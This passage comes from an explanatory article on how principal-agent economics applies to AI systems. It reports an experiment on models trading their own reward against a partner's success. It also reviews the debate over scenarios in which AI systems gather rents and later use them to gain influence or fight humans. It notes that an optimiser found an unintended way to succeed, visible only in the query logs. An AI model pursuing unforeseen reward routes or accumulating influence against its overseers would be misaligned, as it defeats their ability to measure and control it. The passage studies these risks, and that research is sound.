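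Finding the point at which the model switches is more informative. To do this, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the model queried and failed otherwise. The model received a share α of a team reward of 1. Querying reduced its payoff by k and also meant giving up the 0.35, so querying gave the higher payoff when α was greater than 0.35 + k. The prompt stated the payoffs, and each model made 3,015 decisions across different values of α and nine values of k. Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table gives their query rates near it.

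| Model | Querying loses 0.05 | Querying breaks even | Querying gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models, Muse and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost. Fable did so in 98 per cent of the decisions where querying lost it reward. When asked, it identified the action with the higher reward every time, so it was not confused. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Opus queried in 46 per cent of all the losing decisions but in only 15 per cent of those where the loss was 0.05, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. An agent maximising its own reward would not do that.

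The same model could also respond differently in another version of the game. When Malenfant let the agents play the full game, with no scripted partner and a query cost of 0.15, Fable queried in only 6 per cent of cases and Sol in 99 per cent. At that cost, each agent would have earned 0.50 if both had queried and used the warnings, and 0.35 if neither had. Fable queried too much for its own payoff in one version and too little in the other. A designer who measures how a model responds to stated payments in one task should not assume that the result holds in another task, or that it predicts the effect of a training reward.

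### Agency models and the risks of advanced AI

A broader dispute is whether principal-agent theory is informative about much more capable systems. It began with scenarios in which AI systems gradually gain influence and humans lose it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that one of these scenarios, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, required agents to extract enormous rents. A rent is anything an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to get it to do the job, like the human tester's surplus of 0.05. Economists' models usually produce modest rents, and Hanson took this as strong evidence against the scenario.

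Carlier and Davidson (2020) replied that the scenario does not need large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary ones and use them later to gain influence or to fight, and models of delegation do not cover what agents do with their earnings. Carlier and Davidson also thought the models were of little use for understanding accidents, in which a system does something catastrophic that its designer never considered. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out this kind of surprise, so the modest rents they predict are no evidence that it won't happen.

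They added that economists rarely study agents who are more capable than their principals. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The conclusions of economic models also tend to change with the models' details, so results about firms and salespeople may not extend to AI.

Another objection is that human institutions might be unable to enforce contracts against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson were less worried by this because they expected people to stop using systems they could not hold to a contract. That seems right for systems that people can still switch off, but it doesn't help if the failure comes suddenly. Carlier and Davidson also thought the theory could still be useful for estimating the size of AI systems' rents. Phelps and Ranson defend the theory by arguing that a deployed model serves many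 people with different values and often has information they lack, which is the situation principal-agent models describe.

Enforcement is a smaller problem for a designer grading patches, because a program applies the reward rule. But the objection about unknown actions still applies, because she can calculate the expected reward only for plans she has thought of, and training may find others. In Malenfant's game, the intended choice was between querying and answering a local question, but GEPA found a way to succeed without the query. This was visible in the record of queries and would not have been visible from the success rate alone.
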